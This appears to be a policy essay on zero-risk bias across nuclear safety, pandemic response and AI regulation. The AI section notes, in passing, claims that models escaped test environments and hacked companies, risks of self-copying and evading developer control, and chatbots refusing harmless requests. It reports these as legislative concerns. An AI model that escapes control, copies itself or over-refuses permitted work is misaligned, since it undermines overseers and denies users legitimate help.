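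The main objection is that prices changed while the government was also urging people to save electricity, more insistently in some regions than in others. In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns raised mortality, especially on very hot days, when people used less air conditioning. They attributed most of the fall in consumption to the appeals and little of it to prices. If they are right, Neidell and colleagues may have attributed some of the campaigns' effect to prices. Both studies nevertheless find that people died because they used less electricity. Some shortage was unavoidable, since the earthquake and tsunami had put several power stations out of action, but the government could have shortened it by restarting undamaged reactors sooner.

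### Coal in place of reactors in Germany

Germany had 17 working reactors in early 2011. The government had extended their operating lives months earlier, but within days of the Fukushima accident it ordered the oldest ones to stop, and it later set a date for closing them all. The last three shut in April 2023. Germans could learn something from the accident about how regulators and companies fail, but it did not make a tsunami at a German reactor any more likely.

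*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, estimates the effects of the closures. They trained a statistical model on hourly records from power plants to predict how each plant would have run between 2011 and 2017 if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Using data on air pollution, their 2019 version estimated that the extra pollution had killed about 1,100 people a year and put the total cost to society at about $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 put the cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

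Nobody can observe what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors, and the model assumes that wind and solar power would have grown just as fast. If the closures sped up that growth, the estimate is too high. The estimated number of deaths also depends on how dangerous a small increase in air pollution is. Researchers usually assume that every increase does some harm, an assumption similar to LNT for radiation. Someone who dismisses small doses of radiation as harmless but accepts every death predicted from low levels of coal smoke needs a reason for treating the two differently.

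Still, the margin is very large. Suppose that a reactor accident would kill 10,000 people, more than twice the 4,000 eventual deaths that UN agencies projected among those most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl. Ten reactors that each had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of such an accident would cause 10 expected deaths a year. If they were ten times as dangerous, they would cause 100. To match the 2019 estimate of 1,100, they would have to have one such accident between them about every nine years.

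Coal smoke is a diffuse risk. It mostly shortens the lives of people who already have lung or heart disease, and their death certificates don't list the power station as a cause. Germany could have closed coal plants first and reactors later, which by these estimates would have saved more lives. On expected deaths alone, its choice therefore fits the definition of zero-risk bias. It could equally reflect probability neglect, or how easily people recalled pictures from Fukushima. Many Germans had also opposed nuclear power for decades because of its waste.

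### What the accident record leaves out

Nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal. Reactors may have killed few people because the safety rules are strict, so supporters of nuclear power can't infer from this record alone that the rules are too strict, though they often do. The record shows the average danger of reactors under existing rules. Deciding whether to drop a rule requires knowing how much danger that rule removes.

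The Fukushima accident is evidence for stricter rules. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's defences were built for a tsunami of less than 6 metres, and TEPCO had not raised them when a wave of about 14 metres flooded the backup generators in 2011. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake but stood on higher ground, shut down safely. An inquiry for the Japanese parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the company, the government and the regulators. A firm rule about floods would have cost far less than the accident.

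The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three major accidents with core meltdowns: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, somewhat worse than the American benchmark of one in 10,000. But chance would produce three or more accidents about a third of the time if the true rate were one in 10,000, and three or fewer about a tenth of the time if it were one in 3,000. The record is also too short to show which rate is closer to the truth. Risk assessments might settle the question, but they can miss a way an accident could happen, as analysts in the earlier example missed the flood.

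Deaths are only part of the harm an accident does. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated that compensation, decontamination and dismantling the Fukushima plant would cost ¥23.4 trillion, or about €150 billion at the time, and people still cannot live on some of the surrounding land. The American safety goals set no limit for land loss. Including these losses narrows the gap between the harm from Germany's reactor closures and the harm they prevented, but does not close it. At the lowest estimate of their cost, €3 billion a year, the closures would pay for themselves only if the closed reactors would otherwise have had a disaster as expensive as Fukushima every 50 years. For ten reactors, that is a chance of 1 in 500 each per year, twenty times the benchmark.

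The effects of distrust are harder to quantify. Residents who have learned that a company held back a tsunami estimate have good reason to doubt its other numbers, and they may accept a reactor only under a strict rule that anyone can check. If so, relaxing the rule could leave a country with fewer reactors and more coal power.

### The American reform of 2025 and 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA and to consider fixed radiation limits in their place. The order also aims to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. Fortune (2026) reported that the Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, has already stopped using ALARA.

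The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposal that keeps LNT and drops the other rule. It found no alternative to LNT that was ready for use in regulation. It also rejected a fixed limit below which doses would count as harmless, because scientists have not agreed that such a threshold exists. It cited an analysis which found that a threshold, if there is one, would be no higher than 1 rem, well below what a worker is allowed to receive in a year.

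The NRC would remove ALARA from its regulations and instead require companies to take stronger protective measures as doses passed a series of set levels below the limit. The basic limits would stay the same, but workers could exceed the annual limit under a plan that capped their total dose over several years, and companies could apply case by case for higher limits on public doses. The NRC had considered only clarifying what "reasonably" means, but decided that this would not solve the problem permanently.

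The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the agency has confirmed the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the science behind ALARA, while abandoning ALARA itself. LNT implies only that lower doses are safer, so someone still has to decide how much a reduction is worth. The NRC could have decided that by enforcing its own dollar value for each person-rem avoided. Companies could then have stopped once further reductions cost more than that, but they would still have had to make cheap reductions even when doses were already below the set levels.

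The proposal's quantified benefits are small. The NRC estimates that it would save industry $9.53 million a year and federal and state regulators about $0.95 million. At $5,200 per person-rem, those savings equal the value of avoiding about 2,000 person-rem a year, a dose that would cause about one cancer death under LNT. If the changes increased the combined annual dose to workers and the public by more than that, the harm would exceed the estimated savings. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) quotes what appears to be an official list of effects, which includes greater exposure for both groups, with health effects "of unknown magnitude" that are "expected to be minimal".

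The larger case for the change rests on benefits the NRC did not quantify. The argument is that excessive caution about tiny doses may do more harm than the doses themselves by holding back nuclear power. The German estimates show that such harm can be large when coal is the alternative. But they concern reactors that the government closed outright, and it is uncertain how many new reactors ALARA has prevented. Existing plants could also keep their current programmes under the new rules, so any change in doses would depend heavily on what companies chose.

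By early December 2026 the NRC had not adopted the radiation proposal. Public comment closed on August 31, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists February 17, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. The NRC had already completed other rules. In March 2026 it finished a new licensing system for advanced reactors that relies more on risk assessment (American Nuclear Society, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). Congress had ordered that system in 2019, long before the executive order. In October the NRC issued a final rule that lets companies rely on earlier approvals of a reactor design by the Energy Department or the Department of War.

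In November the NRC announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new kinds of reactor and on the issues that matter most for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This follows the principle of spending effort where the risk is greatest, but it requires knowing in advance which issues matter, and the plant's operator and its regulators misjudged that at Fukushima.

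## Pandemics: elimination, vaccine pauses and neglected preparation

With chemicals and radiation, the final reduction in exposure to zero usually prevents no more harm than an equal reduction before it, and often costs more. Infectious disease can be an exception, because a single remaining case can restart an outbreak. Elimination is therefore sometimes the best policy for a disease, but governments have also pursued it for too long. They also spend little between outbreaks on preparing for the next one.

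### When zero is worth more than almost zero

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. When R is above 1, an outbreak grows. When it stays below 1, the outbreak dies out. Suppose that a country has 1,000 cases and each round of infection takes five days:

| R | Further cases before the outbreak ends | Days until fewer than one new case is expected |
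|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 330 |
| 0.8 | 4,000 | 155 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 50 |

If a country has 1,000 new cases every five days and its government holds R, the average number of people each case infects, at 1, it will keep having that many and can never lift its controls. A stricter policy may cost less in total because it ends sooner. But a government that stops just short of zero loses most of this benefit. If it lifts all controls when ten cases remain, and R returns to 2.5, the country will be back to about 1,000 new cases every five days within 25 days.

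The rule of equal returns assumes that each extra unit of spending achieves less than the one before. The opposite can be true when cases are close to zero, so a government cannot find the best policy by comparing small changes in spending. It has to compare the total cost of reaching and maintaining zero cases with the total cost of living with the disease.

Smallpox is the clearest case for eliminating a disease entirely. It killed about 2 million people in 1967, the year the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against it. In a population without immunity, each patient infected roughly five others, so that average would fall below one once more than 80% of people were immune (1 − 1/5). Vaccinators often stopped the spread with fewer people immune by finding each case and vaccinating everyone nearby. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign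 cost about $300 million, and eradication has saved more than $1 billion a year in vaccination, treatment and lost work. If the campaign had stopped after preventing 99% of cases, countries would have had to keep vaccinating.

Smallpox cases stayed at zero because the virus has no animal host and nearly every infection causes a visible rash. Most polio infections cause no symptoms, which makes the last infections much harder to find. WHO and its partners set out in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000. They have prevented more than 99% of cases, but the wild virus was still paralysing children in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025, and the campaign costs about $1 billion a year.

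### Zero-COVID in New Zealand and China

No country could make its elimination of COVID-19 permanent, because the virus kept circulating elsewhere. New Zealand used elimination to gain time. A strict lockdown in March 2020 ended local transmission by June, and border quarantine kept the virus largely out until August 2021. The government gave up elimination that October, when it could not stop the Delta variant in Auckland. By mid-December, 90% of people aged 12 and over had received two doses of vaccine. About 50 New Zealanders had died of COVID-19 by the end of 2021. At the American death rate, more than 12,000 would have died.

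New Zealand's Treasury put the cost of the government's pandemic response at about NZ$66 billion, a fifth of a year's national income. If all of that is counted as the cost of elimination, each death averted cost roughly NZ$5.5 million, a small fraction of the cost per cancer prevented at a typical Superfund site. The true cost of elimination was probably lower, since countries that let the virus spread also spent heavily to support workers and businesses. But the figure excludes the hardship of citizens who spent months abroad waiting for a place in quarantine.

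China kept its policy from January 2020 until December 2022, and by then the virus had changed. The original virus had an R of roughly 2.8 in an unprotected population. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* (Li, 2025) cites an estimate of 4.15 for Sichuan Province in December 2022, when most people had been vaccinated. Controls that prevent 70% of transmission reduce an R of 2.8 to 0.84, so the outbreak dies out, but they reduce an R of 4.15 only to 1.25, so the outbreak grows. China responded with harsher measures, including a lockdown of about two months for most of Shanghai's 25 million people.

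The value of delay had changed too. Zheng Song, an economist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, estimated in March 2022 that lockdowns were costing China at least $46 billion a month. If a wave would kill a million people whenever it came, postponing it by a month would give them about 83,000 more years of life in total, at around $550,000 per year. The median cost per year of life for medical measures in the comparison by Tengs and colleagues was $19,000. Delay is worth far more if a government uses it to make the eventual wave less deadly, as New Zealand did.

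China used only part of the time its zero-COVID policy gained to prepare for reopening. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a billion people were fully vaccinated by September 2021, but the Chinese vaccines worked less well against Omicron, and the government authorized foreign mRNA vaccines only for expatriates. In late November 2022, only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. On December 7, in winter, the government lifted its controls almost all at once. About nine in ten people caught the virus within weeks.

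Officials reported about 81,000 hospital deaths by the end of January. Fung and colleagues found four studies that estimated deaths above the normal number across the country:

| Evidence used | People covered | Estimated excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Online searches for mourning and funeral terms | Everyone | 0.71 million |
| Obituaries | Urban residents | 0.92 million |
| Survey asking families about deaths | Everyone | 1.35 million |
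| Obituaries and online searches | People aged 30 and over | 1.87 million |

None of these studies had access to official death records, and Fung and colleagues rated all four at high risk of bias. The highest estimate, from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, has a margin of error from 0.7 to 4.4 million deaths. Du, Wang and colleagues (2023) modelled the spread of infection and estimated 1.41 million deaths in *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023*. The best data come from an unnamed district of Shanghai, where registers show 20,990 deaths in eleven weeks, compared with about 7,650 expected.

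Even so, the policy as a whole probably saved lives. The study based on funeral searches, *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimates that 1.48 million fewer people than normal died while zero-COVID lasted, which leaves 767,000 lives saved on net after the final wave. Even 1.87 million deaths would be about 1,300 per million people, while the United States had officially reported about 3,300 per million by the end of 2022.

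In 2020, neither country had an alternative that would clearly have prevented more harm, so elimination was not a case of zero-risk bias. By 2022, China had one. A Chinese modelling study published that May projected 1.55 million deaths from reopening and described a safer, gradual way to reopen. A drive to vaccinate older people would have cost far less than the lockdowns. But the government had publicly tied its reputation to eliminating the virus, which gave it political reasons to continue, so the delay doesn't show that its leaders overvalued certainty.

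### Pausing vaccines over rare blood clots

In early 2021, European regulators faced a much smaller risk. By March 10 they had reports of blood clots in 30 of the about 5 million people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine, or 6 per million. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) said this was no more than one would expect without the vaccine. By March 16, 17 EU countries had nevertheless suspended it, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. On March 18 the EMA recommended that countries continue using the vaccine, and most of those that had suspended it resumed within days.

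Clots in general were no more common than usual, which was reassuring, but a few patients had a rare and dangerous combination of clots and low blood platelets. On April 7 the EMA concluded that the vaccine might be causing this condition. Later that month the agency estimated about 19 cases per million doses for people in their twenties and 4 per million for people over 80.

COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people than AstraZeneca's vaccine, Vaxzevria. Tran Kiem, Andronico and colleagues (2021) modelled the vaccine's use in France from May to September 2021 in *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria*. Giving it to people aged 55 and over would prevent 355 deaths from COVID-19 in that group and cause 3 from clots. Among people aged 18 to 29, it would prevent 4 deaths and cause 12. The model assumed that France had other vaccines but could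 not speed up their delivery to replace AstraZeneca's. In Italy, *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60* also found no clear benefit for people in their twenties. The age limits that many countries adopted in April therefore reflected the size of the risk.

A permanent ban for everyone would have been a serious mistake. In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2*, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) roughly estimated that if France and Italy each stopped giving 100,000 doses a day, Italy would have about 9,000 extra deaths and France 1,200. Continuing would cause at most 300 deaths from clots in each country, even if every clot were fatal. But their model left out all other vaccines, and the actual pauses were short.

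The United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on April 13, after six cases of the same syndrome in 6.8 million doses, and resumed it ten days later, with 15 confirmed cases in about 8 million doses. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, compared the clots with what a million doses would prevent over the following month:

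| Group | COVID-19 hospital admissions prevented | COVID-19 deaths prevented | Clotting cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18 to 49 | 297 | 6 | 7 |
| Women aged 50 and over | 2,454 | 394 | 1 |
| Men aged 18 to 49 | 272 | 6 | 1 |
| Men aged 50 and over | 2,821 | 471 | 0 |

Three of the 15 patients had died by then. At that rate, seven cases among younger women would mean one or two deaths, fewer than the six prevented.

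The pause itself led to deaths if people who missed a dose went unprotected. MacNeil and colleagues estimated that six months of vaccination at half the earlier rate would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths and cause 26 clotting cases. Scaled to the ten days of the pause at the full rate, vaccination would have prevented between 65 and 160 deaths and caused about three clotting cases. The actual number of deaths from the pause was lower, because many people got a dose later or chose another vaccine.

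### Did the pauses protect trust?

Announcing the American pause in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, Schuchat and Marks (2021) mainly cited caution and the need to alert doctors, because heparin, often used to treat clots, could make this kind worse. When the FDA lifted the pause, its acting head presented the pause as proof that safety monitoring worked, which implies that a pause can maintain public confidence.

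The medical reason has some support. *Use of COVID-19 Vaccines After Reports of Adverse Events* reported 38 cases and four deaths by July. At least three of the first 15 patients died, so at most one of the 23 later patients did. Doctors may have been treating patients better, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

Trust alone could justify the pause only if the pause persuaded enough people who would otherwise have refused vaccination. Even at the highest estimate of 160 deaths from the pause, about 370,000 extra vaccinations among people over 50 would have been enough to offset them. The surveys show no sign of such a gain. After the pause began, the share of Americans willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49% to 19%. Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, found that hesitancy among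 unvaccinated Americans rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause, rose more slowly during it and levelled off afterwards. This trend is hard to interpret because willing people kept leaving the unvaccinated group by getting vaccinated.

The pauses also did not do the lasting damage that critics feared, at least in Europe. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused with nine that did not, and found that pausing made no statistically significant difference to uptake of AstraZeneca's vaccine or any other. But people in the nine countries had read about their neighbours' pauses, so the comparison could miss harm that crossed borders.

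*Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) used survey answers from more than 35,000 people in the EU and found that hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the AstraZeneca suspensions, then mostly subsided. Hesitancy barely changed among people with high trust in science, but rose by over 8 points more among those with less trust. In the Netherlands, *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) found no change in general willingness to be vaccinated, a slight fall in trust in the campaign, and much less enthusiasm for AstraZeneca than for COVID-19 vaccines in general.

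Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, found that intentions to get vaccinated in and around Luxembourg were falling before the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued its statement on March 18, 2021, and jumped by almost 50 points afterward. The sample was small, and the margin of error runs from about 20 to 80 points. Most governments also resumed using the vaccine within hours, so the study cannot separate the effect of the EMA's reassurance from that of ending the pauses.

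Unlike many people in poorer countries, Europeans who had lost faith in the AstraZeneca vaccine could usually wait for another one. The Democratic Republic of Congo postponed its vaccination campaign after the European suspensions, then gave up 1.3 million of its 1.7 million AstraZeneca doses because it could not use them before they expired. A regulator that considers only its own citizens will not count this harm to people in other countries.

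### Spending too little between outbreaks

Governments that stopped a vaccine over a few cases per million had spent little on preparing for a pandemic. In *Pandemic Risk* (2018), Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers estimated the expected losses from influenza pandemics alone at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of world income. Most of that is the value they placed on lives lost. In 2022, WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on preparedness, including an additional $10.5 billion in international funding.

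Preparation prevents only some of the expected losses, so those losses alone don't show how much to spend. The missing $10.5 billion would pay for itself if it reduced them by just 2.1%, but advocates often overstate how certain that reduction is. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the best-prepared country, but more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19.

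Some preparations have more predictable effects. Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Tan calculated in 2023 that $60 billion for vaccine factories and supplies, plus $5 billion a year to maintain them, would let the world vaccinate 70% of its population within six months of a new virus appearing. They put the expected net benefit at more than $400 billion. The same factories would help against an engineered virus, including one made with help from AI.

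Actual funding is far smaller. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up in 2022 to help fill the gap, had attracted about $3 billion in pledges by the end of 2024, roughly a tenth of the missing sum for each year. Then several large donors cut back. In 2025 the United States closed its main foreign aid agency and cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, and in January 2026 it left WHO. WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%. American officials said that WHO had mishandled COVID-19 and that mRNA vaccines worked poorly against respiratory infections, so forgetting the danger does not fully explain these cuts.

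Governments have made some progress on rules. WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, but countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that result. They missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new one. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), one of the agreement's architects expresses concern about further delay.

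The same mistake about probability may lead the public to demand zero cases during an outbreak and pay little for preparation beforehand. By one estimate, the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 is about 2% a year, or about 40% over 25 years. People who treat the annual risk as zero will see no reason to pay for preparation, but they can't dismiss the danger once an outbreak is killing people. The certainty effect also makes preparation less appealing, because it might cut a 2% risk to 1.5% but can't remove it, whereas a lockdown may offer the prospect of no cases.

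Part of the swing is reasonable, since an outbreak under way justifies more spending than one that may never come. Political incentives would also produce neglect even among people who understood the odds perfectly. Phillips-Robins notes in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022) that every country benefits when another pays to prevent pandemics, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others, and that voters do not reward leaders for preventing distant disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although each dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

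## Which AI dangers laws and company policies single out

The Delaney Clause required regulators to accept no risk from a carcinogen in food, and China tried for almost three years to keep COVID-19 cases at zero. When checking whether AI rules also aim for zero risk, it helps to separate which dangers a rule covers from how much safety it requires, because a law can single out a few frightening dangers and still require very little protection against them.

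### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophe

The thresholds in California's SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident) are only part of its definition of "catastrophic risk". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the model must also do one of three things in that incident:

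- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Some summaries loosen this. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), from a law firm, introduces the list with the words "scenarios such as", which turns a closed list into a set of examples. A reader might conclude that any AI accident with 51 deaths qualifies, or that any escape from control does. Neither is true, as some invented cases show:

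| Invented case | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives terrorists expert help with a nerve agent that kills 60 people | Yes | One incident with listed conduct |
| A model running a power grid makes an ordinary error, and the blackout kills 500 people | No | One incident, but no listed conduct |
| Criminals closely direct a model in a cyberattack that kills 60 hospital patients | Probably not | People supervised the attack |
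| A model acting alone defrauds 200,000 people of $10,000 each | Unclear | Theft is on the list, but the law does not define "single incident" |
| Bad medical advice from a model kills 5,000 people over a year | No | Many incidents and no listed conduct |
| Errors by trading models wipe $2 billion off share prices | No | No listed conduct, and lost share value does not count as property damage |

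The blackout would be sudden, deadly and easy to picture, yet the law leaves it out, so a preference for dramatic events cannot fully explain the list.

The committee gave a different reason, which was that each listed act once required expert knowledge that a frontier model can now supply. This fits the exclusion of information a user could find elsewhere in much the same form. An expert group appointed by the governor also advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed.

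Marginal risk does not fully explain the list either. The committee's analysis also covers propaganda, bias, job losses and the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. It cites research that found chatbots can be more persuasive than people, which is also a new capability, but the definition omits persuasion. The analysis describes deepfakes, bias and job losses as harms that have already occurred, and loss of control as less well established.

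### How much safety the law demands

SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they are doing. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The reporting duty applies well below the 50-person threshold, since it covers any loss of control that injures even one person.

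The law does not specify how safe a model must be. A company that openly accepted a substantial risk in its framework, and followed that framework, would apparently comply. The text that the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces refers to balancing benefits against material risks, and to care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

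Critics and supporters of California's SB 53 largely agree on this description. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for relying on disclosure rather than technical requirements and approval before release.

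California had considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it would not have required zero risk.

New York followed a similar path. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, then signed the final text on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that the amended act defines catastrophic risk exactly as California does. The two laws differ mainly in enforcement. New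 York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, and New York's penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with European and industry rules up to June 2026. It reports that every state bill covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes committed by AI with little human control. Most also covered loss of control. The strictest bills failed, while those close to what companies already did became law.

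### European bans and systemic risks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is stricter in form and covers very different dangers. It originally banned eight practices outright, in bans that took effect in February 2025. They include scoring people on their social behaviour, predicting crimes from personality profiles alone, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring emotions at work or school. These practices mostly harm privacy, equality and freedom, with the harm spread over many people, and none of them threatens mass death.

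A clear rule can therefore address diffuse harm. A legislator can name a practice that causes it, and an inspector can check whether a company does it. A company can also reduce a practice to zero by stopping it, though any benefits of the practice are lost too. The EU still made exceptions where it thought too much good would be lost. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public places to look for abducted people or prevent a terrorist attack, although the act otherwise forbids this.

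The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, such as major accidents and damage to democratic processes. The code has no equivalent of California's single-incident rule.

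### Company thresholds

AI companies wrote safety policies before these laws existed. Most describe dangerous capabilities, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model has one. The company can still release the model if it judges that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

The policies in force in 2025 overlapped heavily with the laws, but they disagreed about manipulation:

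| Rule or policy | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Mass manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | CBRN | If unsupervised | Yes | No |
| EU code of practice | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | Through AI self-improvement | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | CBRN | Under study | Through AI that does AI research | No |

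OpenAI and Google DeepMind had access to much the same research but moved in opposite directions on the diffuse danger of AI persuasion and manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 and left it to usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

OpenAI also published its criteria for setting a threshold. The danger had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or irreparable. The company defined "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above California's limits. Few diffuse risks would meet all five criteria. Job losses could easily be severe enough, but they build up slowly, so governments can respond along the way.

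### Red lines

Campaigners have made the demands closest to zero risk. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including scientists and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. The campaign's examples included catastrophic dangers, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, as well as mass surveillance, social scoring and the impersonation of people.

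Some red lines prohibit uses of AI, and others prohibit behaviours by AI models. A government can comply completely with a ban on giving AI command of nuclear weapons, because it decides who has command. Nobody can guarantee that a model will never copy itself. A developer can make that less likely and test for it, but a red line against a behaviour still requires someone to decide how small a chance is acceptable.

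### The federal proposals

The three main AI bills in the US Congress all concentrate on severe risks from frontier models. None had become law as of early December 2026.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes a bill aimed at "catastrophic risk", with independent audits, incident reports and duties that grow with the size of the developer. A revised version from Representative Lori Trahan sets no binding safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026).

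Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) focused on developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and on a threat to human existence, though he also mentioned disruption to the economy and everyday life.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs names threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and says that models have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. The bill would let the government stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger". Approval before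 release and emergency shutdown are much stronger powers than California's, but a regulator could use either without insisting on zero risk.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control. California's list also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and several crimes.

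According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics said the draft let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. Some may object to any number above zero, while others may object only to the conflict of interest in letting a company choose the number that determines when the government can stop that company's product.

### Does AI policy compare real systems with a perfect world?

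The legal scholar Jiawei Zhang argues in *Nirvana AI Governance* that much AI policy compares AI with an ideal when it should compare it with the existing world, which already contains bias, misinformation and opaque decisions. Zhang draws on the economist Harold Demsetz, who in 1969 criticized economists for treating any gap between reality and an ideal as proof that reality was inefficient. Zhang sees the same error in proposals to give language models a legal duty to tell the truth, since people speak carelessly too, and in demands that AI explain its decisions more fully than any human could.

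Zhang also accuses policymakers of overlooking the downsides of their own rules. Zhang's example is Article 4 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which lists content that services must not produce. Zhang calls this a zero-risk standard that nobody can meet and argues it makes chatbots refuse too many harmless requests.

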